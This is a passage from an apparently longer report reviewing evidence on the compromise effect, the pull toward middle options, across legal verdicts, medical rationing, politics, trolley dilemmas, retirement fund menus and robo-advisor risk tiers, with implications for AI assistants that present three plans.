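In *Panacea or Pandora's Box?*, Guthrie (2003) tested the compromise effect on first-year law students. The students imagined advising a company that had to choose a plot of land for building student apartments.

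| Plot | Distance from campus | Price | Two plots | Three plots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueAcre | 7 miles | $150,000 | 44% | 14% |
| RedAcre | 1 mile | $250,000 | 56% | 77% |
| YellowAcre | half a mile | $580,000 | not in the set | 9% |

RedAcre's share relative to BlueAcre rose from 56% to 84%, a bigger shift than in the Minolta experiment, and its absolute share rose by more than 20 points. Contrast may explain part of this. YellowAcre costs $330,000 more than RedAcre and saves half a mile, while RedAcre costs $100,000 more than BlueAcre and saves six miles, so YellowAcre makes RedAcre look like a good deal as well as a compromise. The experiment shows that people can be drawn to the middle when they choose on a client's behalf, but because the task is closer to shopping than to judging, it provides little evidence of how they would decide someone's guilt.

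One of the experiments by Kelman and colleagues involved a more distinctively legal choice, although it tested the attraction effect. Students advised a professor who believed that her university had denied her tenure because she was a woman. The university offered either $45,000 and an admission of liability, or an affirmative action plan for her department with no payment and no admission. Half the students recommended each. Others saw a third offer, in which the university would admit liability and give $35,000 to the professor's favourite charity. That was plainly worse than the first offer, since she could take the $45,000, donate $35,000 herself and keep the rest. With the third offer in the set, about three-quarters recommended the $45,000. (Guthrie gives the figure as 74%, and Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2013), in *Salience Theory of Judicial Decisions*, as 76%.)

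Bordalo and colleagues suggest that this happens because the smaller payment draws attention to the size of the larger one, so people give money more weight. Whatever the cause, a party that wants its opponent to accept a particular settlement may gain by also offering a worse version of it.

### The jury that had no middle verdict

During the Detroit riots of 1967, a white police officer named Ronald August shot and killed Auburey Pollard, a Black 19-year-old, at the Algiers Motel. The judge at August's trial told the jurors that they could either convict him of first-degree murder or find him innocent. They acquitted him. Many lawyers believed that he was acquitted because the jurors could not choose second-degree murder or manslaughter.

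The psychologist Neil Vidmar tested this belief by asking simulated jurors to judge a similar shooting. *Latitude and Severity of Sentencing Options, Race of the Victim* (Kaplan and Simon, 1972) reports his results. When the only verdicts were innocent and first-degree murder, 54% of jurors acquitted and 46% convicted. When they could also choose manslaughter or second-degree murder, 8% acquitted and 8% convicted of first-degree murder, which leaves 84% for the two verdicts in between. Vidmar also found that jurors acquitted more often as the punishment for the mildest guilty verdict became more severe.

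This apparently very strong pull toward the middle isn't evidence of a compromise effect, because Vidmar added middle options to a pair of extremes. A shop that sold only very basic and professional cameras would also lose most of those sales if it began to stock ordinary ones, since many people want an ordinary camera.

Jurors have an even better reason to choose a lesser charge, since each verdict is supposed to match a different set of facts. Suppose 100 jurors hear the same case. Thirty doubt that the defendant committed any crime, 50 are sure that he killed the victim unlawfully but not that he meant to, and 20 are sure that he planned it. If murder is the only charge and the jurors follow the law, 80 will vote to acquit and 20 to convict. If they can also convict of manslaughter, 30 will vote to acquit, 50 will choose manslaughter and 20 will choose murder. The 50 who switch to manslaughter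 view the evidence the same way in both cases, and they would switch wherever manslaughter appeared on the list.

Vidmar's jurors were slightly less strict. The drop in first-degree convictions from 46% to 8% suggests that many people would rather convict a defendant of too serious a crime than let him go free. But these jurors too may just have picked the closest verdict available.

### Adding a harsher verdict

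A proper test would start with acquittal and manslaughter, then add murder, making manslaughter the middle option. If there is a compromise effect, manslaughter's share relative to acquittal should rise. Kaplan and Simon's experiment includes this comparison, although they ran it for other reasons.

In this study, 307 white students at Wayne State University judged a driver who had killed a pedestrian. The evidence against him was strong, moderate, weak or mixed. Each student chose from one of four lists of verdicts, which described the guilty verdicts by their sentences instead of their legal definitions. Manslaughter carried 1 to 5 years in prison, second-degree murder 5 to 20 years, and first-degree murder 25 years to life. The victim was Black in some versions of the case and white in others, but this made little difference, so the table combines the two.

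| Verdicts on the list | Innocent | Manslaughter | Second-degree murder | First-degree murder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent, first-degree murder (n = 75) | 76% | | | 24% |
| Innocent, second-degree murder (n = 77) | 61% | | 39% | |
| Innocent, manslaughter (n = 84) | 49% | 51% | | |
| All four (n = 71) | 44% | 46% | 8% | 1% |

Comparing the last two rows tests for the effect. Among students who chose either innocent or manslaughter, 51% chose manslaughter when it was the harshest verdict and 52% when two harsher verdicts were available, so its share barely changed when it became a middle option. Second-degree murder was also a middle option on the longest list, but few students chose it when they could convict of manslaughter.

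The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect, because the difference between 51% and 52% has a standard error of about eight points. Many of the students also had little reason to hesitate. For example, 94% acquitted when the evidence was weak. The middle position might matter more in closer cases. With moderate evidence, manslaughter's absolute share rose from 37% to 53% when the harsher verdicts were available, but each group had only 19 students.

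Both experiments asked people to decide alone, whereas real jurors have to agree with one another. Koch and Devine (1999), in *Effects of Reasonable Doubt Definition and Inclusion of a Lesser Charge*, therefore formed 237 students into 49 mock juries of four to seven people. The juries read an edited transcript of a real murder trial and deliberated until they were unanimous. Some could convict only of murder, and others could also convict on a lesser charge. The lesser charge increased the total number of convictions, but only among juries that had received no definition of "reasonable doubt." Murder convictions were more common among juries told that it meant being "firmly convinced" of guilt.

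This was another test of adding a milder verdict, so it has the same ambiguity as Vidmar's. It suggests that the effect of a list of verdicts depends on what else the judge tells the jury. But with four combinations of instructions and only 49 juries, a pattern that appears under one instruction and not another could easily be due to chance. Koch and Devine also found that jurors' individual preferences before deliberation followed a different pattern from the juries' verdicts. That is a problem for most research in this area, which studies individuals.

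### Scotland's third verdict

Scottish criminal courts used to have three verdicts: guilty, not guilty and not proven. Not proven was the middle option in what it suggested about guilt, but legally it was an acquittal, just like not guilty. Critics worried that it gave jurors a comfortable way to avoid convicting.

In three studies, Smithson, Deady and Gracik (2007), in *Guilty, not guilty, or …?*, found instead that not proven replaced outright acquittals more often than convictions. Jurors who chose not proven put the probability of guilt in the middle of the range, while those who acquitted put it lower and those who convicted of manslaughter put it much higher. The evidence seems to have guided their choices at least in part, because these estimates would not necessarily have differed in this way if jurors had chosen not proven merely for being the middle option.

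These jurors also reported more difficulty and conflict than those who returned any other verdict. Similarly, Simonson's shoppers were more likely to call a decision difficult when they chose the middle product. But Smithson and colleagues found no direct evidence that jurors used a third verdict to avoid deciding.

Scotland has since abolished the not proven verdict. The Scottish Parliament passed the *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025* by 71 votes to 46, and it received Royal Assent on 30 October 2025, according to STV News' *Scotland's not proven verdict abolished in all new trials*. Since 1 January 2026, the only verdicts in new trials have been guilty and not guilty. The old rules still cover a jury trial if the court had read the indictment to the jury before that date, as the Law Society of Scotland explains in *Concerns remain as new era begins with not proven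 abolition* (2025).

Comparing Scottish verdicts before and after the change would not reliably show what happened to cases that would have ended in not proven, because the majority needed to convict changed on the same day. The Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict* (2025) puts the new requirement at two-thirds of the 15 jurors, or at least 10 votes, up from a simple majority of 8. The higher threshold could reduce convictions even if every juror who would have chosen not proven now votes to convict. The reforms also allow more detailed research into jury deliberations, which may eventually give better answers than conviction rates.

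### From mock trials to real ones

The verdicts and advice in these legal experiments had no real consequences, and many of the participants were students. Bordalo and colleagues consider the objection that real judges care more about getting the answer right, have more time and information, and know how to pick out the legally relevant facts. They reply that real courtrooms are full of distractions, such as lawyers' rhetoric and conflicting precedents, so simple experiments probably understate the influence of psychology on judges.

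The reply is reasonable, but it is not an empirical finding. Other features of a real trial, such as jury instructions, deliberation and weeks of evidence, could also weaken jurors' preference for the middle option. Having to defend a verdict to other jurors might strengthen that preference, although the evidence on accountability is mixed.

Expertise alone doesn't protect judges from irrelevant information. Bordalo and colleagues describe a study of anchoring in which federal magistrate judges set damages for a man who had lost the use of his legs. Some first had to rule on a baseless motion claiming the case was worth no more than $75,000. Nearly all of them rejected it, but they awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1.25 million from judges who had not seen the motion. No comparable experiment on judges seems to have tested whether a penalty becomes more attractive when adding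 a harsher one makes it the middle option.

### Three patients and one ventilator

A doctor might offer someone with a bad hip either exercise or injections. If she also mentions a hip replacement, the injections become the middle option, and some patients who would have chosen exercise may now choose the injections. Researchers could test for this compromise effect in both patients and doctors, but nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

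The closest test concerns who should receive a treatment instead of which treatment to give. During the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, Heydari, Meyer and Chabris (2025), in *Medical rationing choices of laypeople and clinicians are often illogical and inconsistent*, asked 2,007 American laypeople to allocate one ventilator or one dose of the drug remdesivir. These were the patients in the ventilator version:

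| Patient | Chance of surviving with the ventilator | Life expectancy after surviving |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 11 years |
| B | 21% | 15 years |
| E | 16% | 22 years |

Some participants chose between Patients A and B, and others chose among A, B and E. Adding E makes B the middle option, so under the compromise effect B should have gained on A. Across the ventilator and remdesivir versions, B's share of the choices that went to A or B was 39% without E and 37% with E. About a quarter of the participants who were offered E chose E, so B's share of all choices fell to 29%.

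The comparison involved over 1,300 people, which gives the two-point difference a standard error of about three points. An increase as large as the 10 points Müller found for toothpaste would have been easy to detect. The researchers preregistered the compromise effect only as an exploratory question, but that is more of a concern when a result is positive.

People may have been less drawn to the middle because they had a principle to follow. When Heydari and colleagues asked about general policies, 17% of laypeople most favoured giving the ventilator to the patient most likely to survive, which means choosing A from either set. Another 17% preferred to multiply the chance of survival by life expectancy. This gives about 2.8 years for A, 3.2 for B and 3.5 for E, which means choosing B from the pair and E from the three. Nobody following either rule would switch from A to B when E was added.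 Those following the second would switch from B to E, which could have hidden a small compromise effect among everyone else.

The study shows that medical training doesn't make people immune to context. Among 618 clinicians who chose between A and B, 37% chose B. The share rose to 45% among another 638 who could also choose a patient worse off than B on both measures. This is an attraction effect, which Schwartz and Chapman had already tested in physicians in 1999. The clinicians never saw the set that made B a compromise, so the study didn't test the compromise effect in them.

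### Extra treatments and the existing plan

A different context effect has had more influence in medicine. In 1995 Redelmeier and Shafir asked doctors about a patient with hip osteoarthritis whom they were about to refer to a surgeon. When the doctors could also try one new drug, 47% tried it. When they could choose between two new drugs, only 28% tried either. The usual explanation is that choosing between the drugs was difficult, so more doctors kept to the existing plan of referral alone.

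*Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians* (Altinger, Maher and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result from a randomized trial with 402 American doctors. The trial used an updated version of the hip case and a new case about a patient with back pain who wanted more opioids. Doctors departed from the existing plan in 44% of decisions when they saw one alternative and 62% when they saw two or more. The increase was larger in the opioid case, from 31% to 56%, and offering three or four alternatives had no greater effect than offering two.

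Neither experiment tested the compromise effect. The alternatives in the newer trial were all anti-inflammatory drugs with similar risks and benefits, so none was a middle option between two others. The reversal is still a reason to be careful about applying consumer research to clinics. Doctors and designers of medical software had a well-known reason to keep lists of treatments short, but the newer, larger experiment supports lengthening them.

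Health insurance choices provide some indirect evidence about patients. *Giving more detailed information about health insurance* reports an experiment in Toronto and Paris in which people were more likely to choose a medium level of coverage when they received more detail about the plans. The title uses the term "compromise options" for this coverage, but the researchers changed the amount of information, not the range of plans. The extra detail may have persuaded people that medium coverage was good value.

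### Why an extreme proposal is hard to study

Political campaigners sometimes hope that a radical demand will make a moderate one look reasonable. Experiments give the idea some support. Herne (1997) tested the compromise effect directly in experiments on policy choices, and Heydari and colleagues cite earlier work that found context effects in choices among policies and political candidates. Researchers can hold everything except the options constant in such experiments, which isn't possible in real politics.

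Suppose a town is deciding whether to repair its old flood wall for $10 million or build a new one for $30 million, and residents are evenly divided. A councillor then proposes a $100 million tidal barrier. A month later, among residents who favour one of the first two plans, 60% prefer the new wall. This shift fits the pattern of a compromise effect, but it could have several other causes.

Residents may now believe the risk of flooding is worse than they had supposed, because a councillor thinks the town needs a $100 million barrier. A new wall would then be more attractive on its merits. Residents may also have formed a coalition. People who want the barrier but know it will lose can agree to support the new wall, and people who want only repairs may support the wall to stop the barrier, though it is neither group's first choice. The proposal will also have put floods in the local news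 for weeks, and attention to a problem tends to help any plan that addresses it.

Timing adds another difficulty. The councillor may have proposed the barrier because a recent storm had already shifted opinion toward spending more, in which case opinion would have moved without her proposal.

Elections have the same problems, and a new candidate also brings a personality, a campaign and loyal supporters. The similarity effect can also hurt a moderate candidate. Suppose a moderate and a conservative have 50% each, and a radical enters the race and takes 10 points from the moderate. The conservative now leads by 50 to 40. To retake the lead, the moderate must win more than five points from the conservative by looking like a compromise. The election result alone doesn't show whether the compromise effect occurred, because she could gain votes from it and still lose, or win for other reasons.

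A survey experiment can avoid most of this by giving every resident the same facts about flooding, then randomly varying whether the barrier is on the list. But it can't show how much of the change in a real campaign comes from the list, because the beliefs, alliances and news coverage it removes are a large part of politics.

### A middle option that kills two people

People might be especially reluctant to compromise on moral questions, where the middle course can seem to combine two wrongs. Shallow, Iliev and Medin tested this in *Trolley problems in context* (2011), using a well-known philosophical dilemma in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can save them by flipping a switch that diverts the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, the bystander can save them only by pushing a large person off a bridge into the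 trolley's path. Most people approve of flipping the switch and disapprove of pushing.

The researchers combined the two versions. Pushing killed one person, doing nothing let five die, and flipping the switch killed either two or four. Flipping the switch was therefore in the middle on both the number of deaths and how objectionable the act was. They asked 168 students to rate each action from −3 (disapprove) to +3 (approve), with these average results:

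| Actions in the set | Push (1 dies) | Flip the switch | Do nothing (5 die) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch kills 2, no option to push (n = 42) | | 1.07 | −0.40 |
| Switch kills 2, with option to push (n = 43) | −1.33 | −0.95 | 0.23 |
| Switch kills 4, no option to push (n = 19) | | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Switch kills 4, with option to push (n = 21) | −0.24 | −0.57 | −0.86 |

In both cases, people approved of the switch less when they could also push, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they liked compromises. When the switch killed two people, the proportion who approved of it fell from 79% to 23%.

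Shallow and colleagues interpret the results as a similarity effect, in which a new option hurts the existing option it most resembles. Another group of students rated only pushing and doing nothing, at −0.70 and 0.19. Adding a switch that killed two people, which is close to the one death from pushing, lowered the rating for pushing to −1.33. Adding a switch that killed four, which is close to the five deaths from doing nothing, lowered the rating for doing nothing to −0.86.

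The compromise effect concerns choices, however, and someone who disapproves of every action may still have to pick one. The relevant comparison is therefore between the ratings for the switch and for doing nothing. When the switch killed two people, it went from well ahead of doing nothing to well behind, which is strong evidence against a compromise effect. When it killed four, its lead grew slightly, from 0.05 to 0.29 points. That increase is far too small to be meaningful in groups of about 20, but it shows that a fall in approval doesn't always mean a fall in relative preference.

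### Where the evidence is strongest

Law has the best evidence that the compromise effect extends beyond shopping. Kelman and colleagues found it in legal decisions, and Guthrie found a large shift in advice to a client, though the verdicts in Kaplan and Simon's experiment showed no sign of it. Politics has the next best evidence, but only a few experiments have tested the effect directly on policy choices, and real campaigns can't add much. The evidence is weaker in medicine, where the one large test showed no effect. That test was about choosing patients, so the effect could still appear in choices between treatments. Moral dilemmas have the weakest evidence, since people mostly turned against the middle action in the only direct test.

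This order suggests that the effect is more likely when people weigh costs against benefits for themselves or a client than when they apply a rule about guilt, fairness or killing, though the studies differ in too many other ways to establish this. If this is true, an AI assistant that lists settlement offers for a client influences the choice more than one that lists verdicts for a juror, even if both lists have an obvious middle.

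## Do fund menus and risk tiers steer savers toward the middle?

Retirement saving is the closest long-standing parallel to an assistant that offers a cautious, a moderate and a bold plan. In a defined contribution plan, such as an American 401(k), workers choose how to invest their savings from a menu of funds set by the plan sponsor, usually their employer. The funds differ mainly in risk, and many workers know little about investing.

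### The same two investments in three menus

Benartzi and Thaler (2002), in *How Much Is Investor Autonomy Worth?*, tested whether the menu affects how much risk savers want to take. They used four investments, from A (the safest) to D (the riskiest), and arranged them in three menus that all included B and C. The participants belonged to the retirement plan of the University of California, Los Angeles, according to Lippi (2014), in *Does menu design influence retirement investment choices?*

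| Menu | Position of B | Position of C | Preferred C to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | middle | riskiest | 29% |
| B, C | safest | riskiest | 39% |
| B, C, D | safest | middle | 54% |

Replacing A with D turned a clear preference for B into a slight preference for C, a shift of 25 points. Adding D to the pair raised support for C by 15 points. This is the fairer figure to compare with the 22-point shift for the Minolta cameras, because both come from adding a single extreme option.

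Mitchell and Utkus (2004), in *Lessons from Behavioral Finance*, conclude that savers followed a simple rule of avoiding extremes rather than choosing according to a consistent attitude to risk. But the choice was hypothetical, and savers may also have taken the menu as a hint about what people normally hold.

### How firm are preferences about risk?

*Libertarian Paternalism* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2003) describes another part of Benartzi and Thaler's research, in which they asked employees to bring in their latest retirement statement. Each employee saw the range of retirement incomes they could expect from three portfolios, labelled only A, B and C. One was the employee's own, and the others matched the average and the median choices of their colleagues. On average, employees rated the average portfolio as highly as their own and the median portfolio significantly higher. Only about a fifth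 preferred their own portfolio to the median one.

Employees weren't simply copying their colleagues, because the labels hid whose portfolio was whose. But extremeness aversion may have contributed, since anyone whose own portfolio was riskier or safer than both of the others saw it at one end of the set.

Benartzi and Thaler take the result as evidence that investors lack well-defined preferences. Investors may instead know what retirement income they want but not which funds would produce it. They could then reasonably reject their own portfolio after seeing its likely results. But this doesn't easily explain the experiment with three menus, where B and C were the same investments each time.

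Presentation can also change choices when the menu stays the same. Mitchell and Utkus describe an experiment by the same researchers in which savers put an average of 63% into stocks after seeing one-year returns, and 81% after seeing 30-year returns.

Still, savers have some stable preferences. In research summarized by MIT Sloan, Choukhmane and de Silva examined how savers responded to different default funds, the funds that receive their money unless they choose something else. The researchers estimate that 94% of investors would want to hold some stocks if nothing discouraged them from taking part, and that adjusting a portfolio costs the equivalent of $160, including the trouble it takes. A saver could firmly prefer to hold stocks and still be unsure whether to choose B or C.

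### Italian pension funds

Lippi looked for a preference for the middle in real pension choices. Under a 2007 reform, Italy asked workers where to put their severance pay. Those who chose an occupational pension fund also had to pick one of its investment lines, which the fund listed from safest to riskiest. Lippi studied 27 funds, which had 1.73 million members at the end of 2007, and followed them until 2011. He left out workers who had made no choice, since the law put them in the line with no risk.

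In funds with a no-risk and a balanced line, 71% of these members were in the balanced line. In funds that also had a riskier growth line, 76% were. Lippi's figures for the concentration of choices imply that the other members of the three-line funds split about equally between the no-risk and growth lines. Among members of those funds who were in either the no-risk or the balanced line, about 87% were therefore in the balanced line. That is roughly 15 points higher than in the two-line funds, a difference similar to those in many of the experiments.

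However, this comparison is not an experiment, and because each fund serves a particular category of workers, some funds' members may want more risk than others'. The differences were highly significant in Lippi's tests, but those tests treat every member as an independent observation. Only 19 funds had two or three lines, so a few unusual funds could account for the whole difference.

His other comparison is weaker. The low-risk line had 35% of members in funds with four lines and 67% in funds with five, where it was the middle line. But only two funds had five lines, and the concentration figures imply that the line's share in those funds was about 52%, not 67%. The low-risk line was also between other lines in both menus, so it moved to the exact centre from another inner position, not from an end.

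### Splitting money evenly

Savers can usually divide their money among several funds, so the menu can also influence how they split it. Benartzi and Thaler (2001), in *Naive Diversification Strategies in Defined Contribution Saving Plans*, found that some investors divide their contributions evenly among the *n* funds on offer, which they call the 1/*n* strategy.

In one of their experiments, participants divided their savings between two funds. Some had a stock fund and a bond fund, while others had one of these and a balanced fund, which holds both stocks and bonds. The table compares the average result with an even split, assuming the balanced fund is half stocks.

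| Funds on offer | Share in stocks with an even split | Average share in stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Stock and bond | 50% | 54% |
| Stock and balanced | 75% | 73% |
| Bond and balanced | 25% | 35% |

Part of this difference is unavoidable. A saver offered only a bond fund and a balanced fund can't put more than 50% into stocks. But a saver offered the stock and balanced funds can hold 54% in stocks by putting 8% into the stock fund and the rest into the balanced fund. The average of 73% suggests that many participants didn't make that adjustment.

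Even splitting differs from the compromise effect because it doesn't depend on where a fund sits in the range. Suppose a saver puts half her money into a bond fund and half into a balanced fund that is half stocks. If the sponsor adds a stock fund, she puts a third into each. Her share in stocks rises from 25% to 50%, but she still puts equal amounts into the bond and balanced funds. Under the compromise effect, the balanced fund's share would grow relative to the bond fund's.

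Adding a duplicate fund also helps distinguish the two mechanisms. If a plan with one stock fund and one bond fund adds a second, nearly identical bond fund, a saver who splits her money evenly among the funds will reduce her stock holdings from 50% to 33%. Extremeness aversion doesn't explain this shift, because the range of risk hasn't changed.

Evidence from actual plans is mixed. *Individual Account Investment Options and Portfolio Choice*, which uses several years of data from American 401(k) plans, found that the share of a plan's options in an asset class significantly affects how much its members invest in that class. Most of the funds that sponsors added were high-cost, actively managed stock funds, so the growing menus may have led savers to pay higher fees as well as hold more stocks.

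Vanguard's records for more than 570,000 savers in 639 plans suggest a weaker effect. Most of these savers split their contributions evenly, but only among the funds they had picked, usually fewer than four. The number they picked didn't depend on the length of the menu, and the proportion of stock funds on offer was only marginally related to how much they invested in stocks. A preference for the middle could still influence which funds people pick, but these records don't show whether it does.

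### When the list changes the measurement

An adviser who first measures how much risk a client wants may not avoid the influence of the menu, because the options offered in the measurement may also influence the answers. *Measuring and Controlling for the Compromise Effect When Estimating Risk Preference Parameters* (Beauchamp, Benjamin and colleagues, 2018) found this effect in an online experiment with 550 people.

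The researchers used a multiple price list, a common tool. In one example, participants chose between a gamble and each of seven sure amounts, listed from $57.00 down to $53.60. The gamble had a 10% chance of winning $100 and a 90% chance of winning $50, so it was worth $55 on average. People normally take the highest sure amounts and switch to the gamble somewhere down the list. Someone who switches while the sure amount is still above $55 seems to like risk, and someone who switches only below $55 seems to dislike it.

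Beauchamp and colleagues randomly assigned participants to five versions of the lists. The highest and lowest amounts stayed the same, but the five between them varied. They clustered near the top in one version, which put the middle row above $55, and near the bottom in another, which put it below $55. A person who always switched near the middle row would seem to like risk in the first version and dislike it in the second. The researchers use "compromise effect" broadly, since they didn't add or remove an extreme option.

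They applied the same method to lists involving losses. With the amounts clustered away from zero, they used a standard model and estimated that a loss counted for about 1.75 times as much as an equal gain. With the amounts clustered toward zero, the estimate was 1.06, which is statistically indistinguishable from no loss aversion. Measured risk aversion for gains also differed between the two versions.

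To correct for this, Beauchamp and colleagues added a term for each row's position. In their model, a person takes the sure amount in row *i* when

(value of sure amount − value of gamble) / *σ* + *cᵢ* > *ε*

Here *σ* sets how much the difference in value matters relative to everything else, *ε* is random variation in the person's preferences, and *cᵢ* is the influence of the row. If *cᵢ* is positive in the top rows and negative in the bottom ones, people are more likely to take the sure amount at the top and the gamble at the bottom, which moves the switch closer to the middle. The seven *cᵢ* terms add up to zero, so on average they favour neither option.

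The estimated terms had this pattern. With them in the model, the measures of risk preference were similar in all five versions, although a slight, statistically uncertain shift in loss aversion remained. The combined estimate of loss aversion was 1.31. The researchers roughly estimate that the effect of position in the first and last rows equaled 17% to 23% of the gamble's monetary value.

These figures may overstate what happens in a shorter questionnaire. Participants went through 64 lists and may have tired. They also marked only the point where they switched, and the software filled in the other rows. The researchers acknowledge that this could have encouraged answers near the middle. The lists about gains, the only ones that could lead to real payments, showed the same kind of bias in measured risk aversion, but the loss aversion estimates also depend on hypothetical choices.

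### From a questionnaire to a risk tier

A robo-advisor is an automated investment service that often uses a questionnaire to recommend a portfolio. A simple version asks about the client's goals, finances and attitude to risk, scores each answer, and adds up the scores. It then uses cut-offs to place the client in a tier, such as cautious, moderate or bold, and each tier has its own mix of stocks and bonds.

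An answer's position in the list can matter as soon as the client starts answering questions. For example, two services might ask how far savings could fall in a year before the client would sell, with answers worth 1 to 5 points. One lists falls of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 30%, and the other lists 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. A client who is unsure and picks the middle answer gets 3 points from both, even though she has accepted a 15% fall in one case and a 30% fall in the other. A client who knows her limit is 20% gives both services the same answer but gets 4 points from the first and 2 from the second.

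The order of the answers can matter too. *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market* (2026) reports a survey of experienced American investors and a preregistered randomized trial with a leading Chinese robo-advisor. In the survey, answer order substantially affected responses to common risk-tolerance questions. In the trial, it significantly affected both the service's assessment of its clients and their investments. This is good evidence that a small design choice in a questionnaire can affect real investments, but an order effect doesn't necessarily mean that people prefer the middle option.

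The number of tiers and their labels can also influence the result. If a service offers portfolios with 20%, 50% and 80% in stocks, the 50% portfolio is in the middle. If it replaces the 20% portfolio with one entirely in stocks, the 80% portfolio becomes the middle one, and the service may now call it "moderate." Even a common label can cover a lot of risk. Under the Italian supervisor's guidelines, as Lippi describes them, a "low risk" line could have an expected loss of up to 30% in a year, and a "balanced" line one of 30% to 50%.

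Advisers and clients may also disagree about what suits an average person. InvestmentNews' *Advisors' equity recommendations often exceed client preferences, study finds* reports a study in which advisers suggested an average of 48% in stocks for a hypothetical retired couple aged 65 with average risk tolerance. Investors of that kind said they wanted 39% but held 45%. Advisers' influence may explain why these investors' holdings were closer to the advisers' recommendation than to their own stated preference, but the comparison doesn't establish that.

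### When clients can override the recommendation

Some services let clients reject the recommended tier and choose another. If the screen shows one safer and one riskier alternative, the recommended tier is always in the middle. Clients who accept it may be drawn to its middle position, but they may also trust the advice or want to avoid the effort of changing it.

Defaults can strongly influence savers even when they sit at one end of the range. Mitchell and Utkus report that when a large American firm began enrolling new employees automatically, participation rose from 37% to 86%, and most participants kept the default saving rate and the conservative default investment. Beshears, Mason and Benartzi (2022) offer policymakers guidance on choosing a default from many ordered options, such as contribution rates. A high acceptance rate for a recommended middle tier is weak evidence of a compromise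 effect, because clients may simply be following the recommendation. A better test would recommend the same tier to everyone in a group of similar clients, but randomly vary whether the other two tiers were both safer, both riskier, or one of each.

*Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices* (Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi, 2026) reports a randomized trial with clients of a leading French robo-advisor. Some clients saw graphs explaining their recommended risk score and portfolio, and others saw the standard screens. The explanations did not produce the increase in acceptance that earlier research had suggested. Explaining a recommendation may still help clients judge it, but a service can't assume that clients will be more likely to follow it.

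Toulouse School of Economics' *Do robots make us better investors?* describes a service whose clients could accept, ignore or adapt its recommendations. After signing up, clients logged in more often, adjusted their portfolios more and took more risk. So people can change their holdings substantially after receiving advice they are free to reject, but the results don't show whether these clients moved toward the middle tier.

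Under the European Union's MiFID II rules, a firm that gives investment advice must ask about a client's knowledge and experience, finances, ability to bear losses, objectives and risk tolerance. The firm remains responsible for the assessment even when software carries it out. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission issued guidance in 2017 asking robo-advisors to consider whether their questions are clear and gather enough information, and how to handle inconsistent answers. It also suggested explaining why a recommended portfolio may suit a client better than one the client chooses. The rules and guidance concern whether a portfolio suits the client, and don't set how many risk tiers a service must offer or how much risk the middle one should carry.

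### How AI plans differ from fund tiers

A bakery owner who asks an assistant for three plans is in a similar position to a saver choosing among three funds. Both have to weigh risk against possible gain, may not know how much risk they want, and depend on someone else to set the range of options. The experiment with three menus gives some reason to expect that replacing the market stall with a ten-shop plan would make the three-shop plan more attractive. This is an inference from investment choices, since none of these studies tested business plans written by an AI model.

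Fund tiers are also much easier to inspect than an assistant's options. A sponsor sets the tiers in advance and offers the same ones to many people, so a regulator can compare the menus of different plans and check what each fund holds. Lippi could study 27 funds because their accounts recorded how many members were in each line. An assistant can write a new set of plans for every bakery owner. An auditor can learn little from one set about whether the assistant tends to put certain kinds of plan in the middle, and the owner can't see what it offered anyone else.

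A fund's record of gains and losses also gives savers a common scale for comparing risk. Three business plans may differ in debt, staffing and working hours as well as profit, so it can be hard to say which is in the middle, even if the assistant labels one that way. A saver who can't decide between two funds can also split her money between them, whereas the bakery owner has to choose one plan.

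## When does the pull toward the middle grow or fade?

Experiments on the compromise effect have found shifts of more than 30 points toward the middle, shifts near zero, and shifts away from the middle. Some of this variation comes from the options themselves. The rest may depend on who is choosing, under what conditions, and who put the options together.

The evidence on these moderators, meaning conditions that change the size of an effect, is less precise than the evidence for the effect itself. Testing whether time pressure weakens the compromise effect, for example, requires measuring the effect with and without pressure and subtracting one from the other, which takes four groups of people. With 90 people in each group, the difference has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, as large as the entire effect on purchases in Müller's toothpaste study, so studies of that size can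 detect only large changes.

### Not knowing what you want

Simonson proposed that people choose the middle option when they are unsure how much each attribute matters to them. *Understanding the mechanism and determinants of compromise effects* (Sheng, Parker and Nakamoto, 2005) tested a version of this idea in which people minimize their expected loss, meaning how far they expect their choice to fall short of the option that would suit them best.

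*Swipe now, regret later?* (Hung, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three options in a row, where a person loses one unit of value for each place their choice is from the best option. Someone who thinks each option is equally likely to be the best expects to lose 1 unit by choosing either extreme (⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × 2), but only ⅔ of a unit by choosing the middle. With just two options, neither would be safer than the other.

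The middle stops being the safest choice once the person is more than 50% sure that one of the extremes is best. If a bakery owner thinks the market stall has a 60% chance of suiting her best, the second shop 30% and the bold plan 10%, her expected loss is 0.5 for the stall and 0.7 for the second shop. Confidence should therefore weaken the effect, and Hung and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which self-confident people were less likely to choose the middle option.

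Familiarity should work the same way, because people who have tried the options know better what they like. Liu and Trueblood tested this in *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice* with 199 online workers, 40 of whom they excluded for inaccurate work. The workers chose among short counting jobs, such as counting the circles on four screens of 12 shapes, three screens of 16 or two screens of 24. Some workers made one round of choices without doing the jobs, then a second round in which they had to do the jobs they chose.

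Experience changed what these workers liked. When only two jobs were available, about half chose the one with more screens in the first round, but only about a third did in the second. They still compared the jobs with one another, though. To the researchers' surprise, both jobs were less popular in the middle than at an end. In the first round, the job with more screens drew 47% of choices at an end and 21% in the middle. In the second, it drew 32% and 16%. Since the compromise effect was reversed from the start, the experiment can't show whether familiarity weakens the usual effect.

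There is even less evidence about expertise, since the ventilator study didn't test the compromise effect in clinicians.

### Avoiding losses and seeking gains

People with a prevention focus care most about safety and avoiding losses, while people with a promotion focus care most about gains and ambitions. Mourali, Böckenholt and Laroche (2007), in *Compromise and Attraction Effects under Prevention and Promotion Motivations*, found that prevention-focused consumers were more susceptible to the compromise effect and less susceptible to the attraction effect. Asking people to justify their choices strengthened the influence of these motives.

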